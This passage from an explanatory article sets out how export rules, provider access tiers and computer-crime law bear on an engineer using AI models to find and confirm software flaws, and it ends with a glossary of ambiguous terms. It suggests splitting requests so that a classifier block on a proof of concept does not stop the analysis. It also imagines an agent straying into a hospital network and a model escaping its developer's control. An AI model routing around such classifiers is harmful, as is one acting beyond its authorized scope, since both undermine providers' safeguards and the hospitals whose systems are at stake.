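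Her request also closely resembles the one that Anthropic said led to the letter. SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools* (2026) quotes the company's description of the jailbreak as "asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any software flaws". The article also tells security managers that the government had put automated vulnerability discovery in the same category as weapons systems and nuclear technology. That is misleading, because the letter named two models but no activity, and the EAR cover nearly every civilian product in the United States. A manager who believed the article might have stopped the engineer from reviewing her own company's code with any AI model.

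Under computer-crime law, where she runs the proof of concept matters more than which model wrote it. Suppose the flaw lets one hospital see another's orders by changing a number in the web address. Her employer's permission is enough if she tests it on a server with invented orders. Testing on the live site could expose real records. If a hospital runs the software on its own machines, that hospital would have to agree to the test. If a model acting as an agent moved from the test server into a hospital's network, she would face the unsettled question of whether anyone had intended the intrusion.

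The state laws would apply to her request only if something went badly wrong, for instance if the model escaped its developer's control and a patient was hurt. Even then the developer, not she, would have to file the report. She can read the developer's published safety framework, but it won't tell her whether a particular request will succeed.

For the same few lines of code, her company might need only Anthropic's lowest verified tier, Defense Access, but OpenAI's higher tier, Daybreak Red. Anthropic says all users may look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but warns that its classifiers may interrupt work to validate exploits. Defense Access includes confirming vulnerabilities, and her company's work on its own products counts as internal use. OpenAI's lower tier, Daybreak Blue, covers code review and triage, while developing a proof-of-concept exploit comes under Daybreak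 Red. SiliconANGLE similarly reports that Blue doesn't support checking whether a newly found vulnerability is exploitable.

Without either approval, she would probably get an analysis from GPT-6 Astra and have about an even chance with Opus 5.5, judging by the results from Saebo and colleagues. She should expect both to refuse the proof of concept. It would be sensible to ask for the analysis separately, so that a block on the proof of concept doesn't also block the explanation of the flaw. For a flaw like the one in the ordering site, she could then write the demonstration by hand in a few minutes.

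That example also shows that two careful definitions of danger can give very different results. On the scale Saebo and colleagues use, her proof of concept would probably get the top rating, because an attacker could steal orders just by trying other numbers. Under the export rules, it would not count as intrusion software, for the same reason the library script doesn't.

### The same words with different meanings

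Several words in the notices mean something different in the law or in news coverage of it. The engineer would come across most of them in one afternoon.

| Word | In providers' notices and policies | In law |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Work such as penetration testing and building attack tools, which approved users may do | In the EU code, "cyber offence" is the risk that a model enables large-scale attacks, not a crime |
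| Exploit | Anything from a harmless demonstration to a working attack | Under the export rules, usually an item that needs no license, unlike the tools that generate or deliver some exploits |
| Authorized | The system's owner has agreed to the work, or the provider has approved the user | In computer-crime law, permission to use the computer; in export law, usually a license or an exception |
| High-risk | A type of request, such as writing exploits | In the EU AI Act, certain uses of AI, such as some in hiring or medical devices |
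| Access | Permission to use a model, or a tier of a programme | In computer-crime law, getting into a computer; in export law, something that may or may not count as an export |
| Restricted | A filter has stopped a request or limited an account | A license requirement or ban that applies to certain items, users or destinations |

"Exploit" is a particularly unreliable word. Saebo and colleagues note that public code collections are inconsistent about which programs they call exploits and which they call proofs of concept. An engineer who asks for "an exploit to prove it" may only want to cause a crash on her own laptop. Campbell and colleagues' results suggest that the word alone could make a refusal more likely, at least on the older models, so she would do better to describe the effect she wants to see.

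The engineer's employer sells to hospitals, so its compliance staff may know "high-risk" from European rules on AI in medical devices. Anthropic uses "High Risk Dual use" for activities that have legitimate defensive purposes, such as vulnerability exploitation, so a test can fall in that category even if it endangers no patient. OpenAI also uses "High" to grade a whole model, below Critical. A message about high-risk activity therefore doesn't indicate whether her company's product is high-risk under the AI Act.

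The word "authorized" probably causes the most serious misunderstandings, because different parties grant different kinds of authorization. Her employer can let her test its server, but that doesn't turn off a provider's classifiers. OpenAI can approve her company for Daybreak, but according to its developer documentation, this approval does not set the scope of a test, so she would still need a hospital's consent before touching its systems. In June, even both kinds of permission would not have removed Anthropic's need for a license from BIS.

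People who lose access to a model can usually tell which sense of "restricted" applies. Helton's blocked request returned a message about "restrictions on violative cyber content" that cited Anthropic's Usage Policy and offered a form for requesting an adjustment. A company's safeguards usually block one request or one account while other people keep using the model, whereas under the June letter every customer lost access to two models at once.
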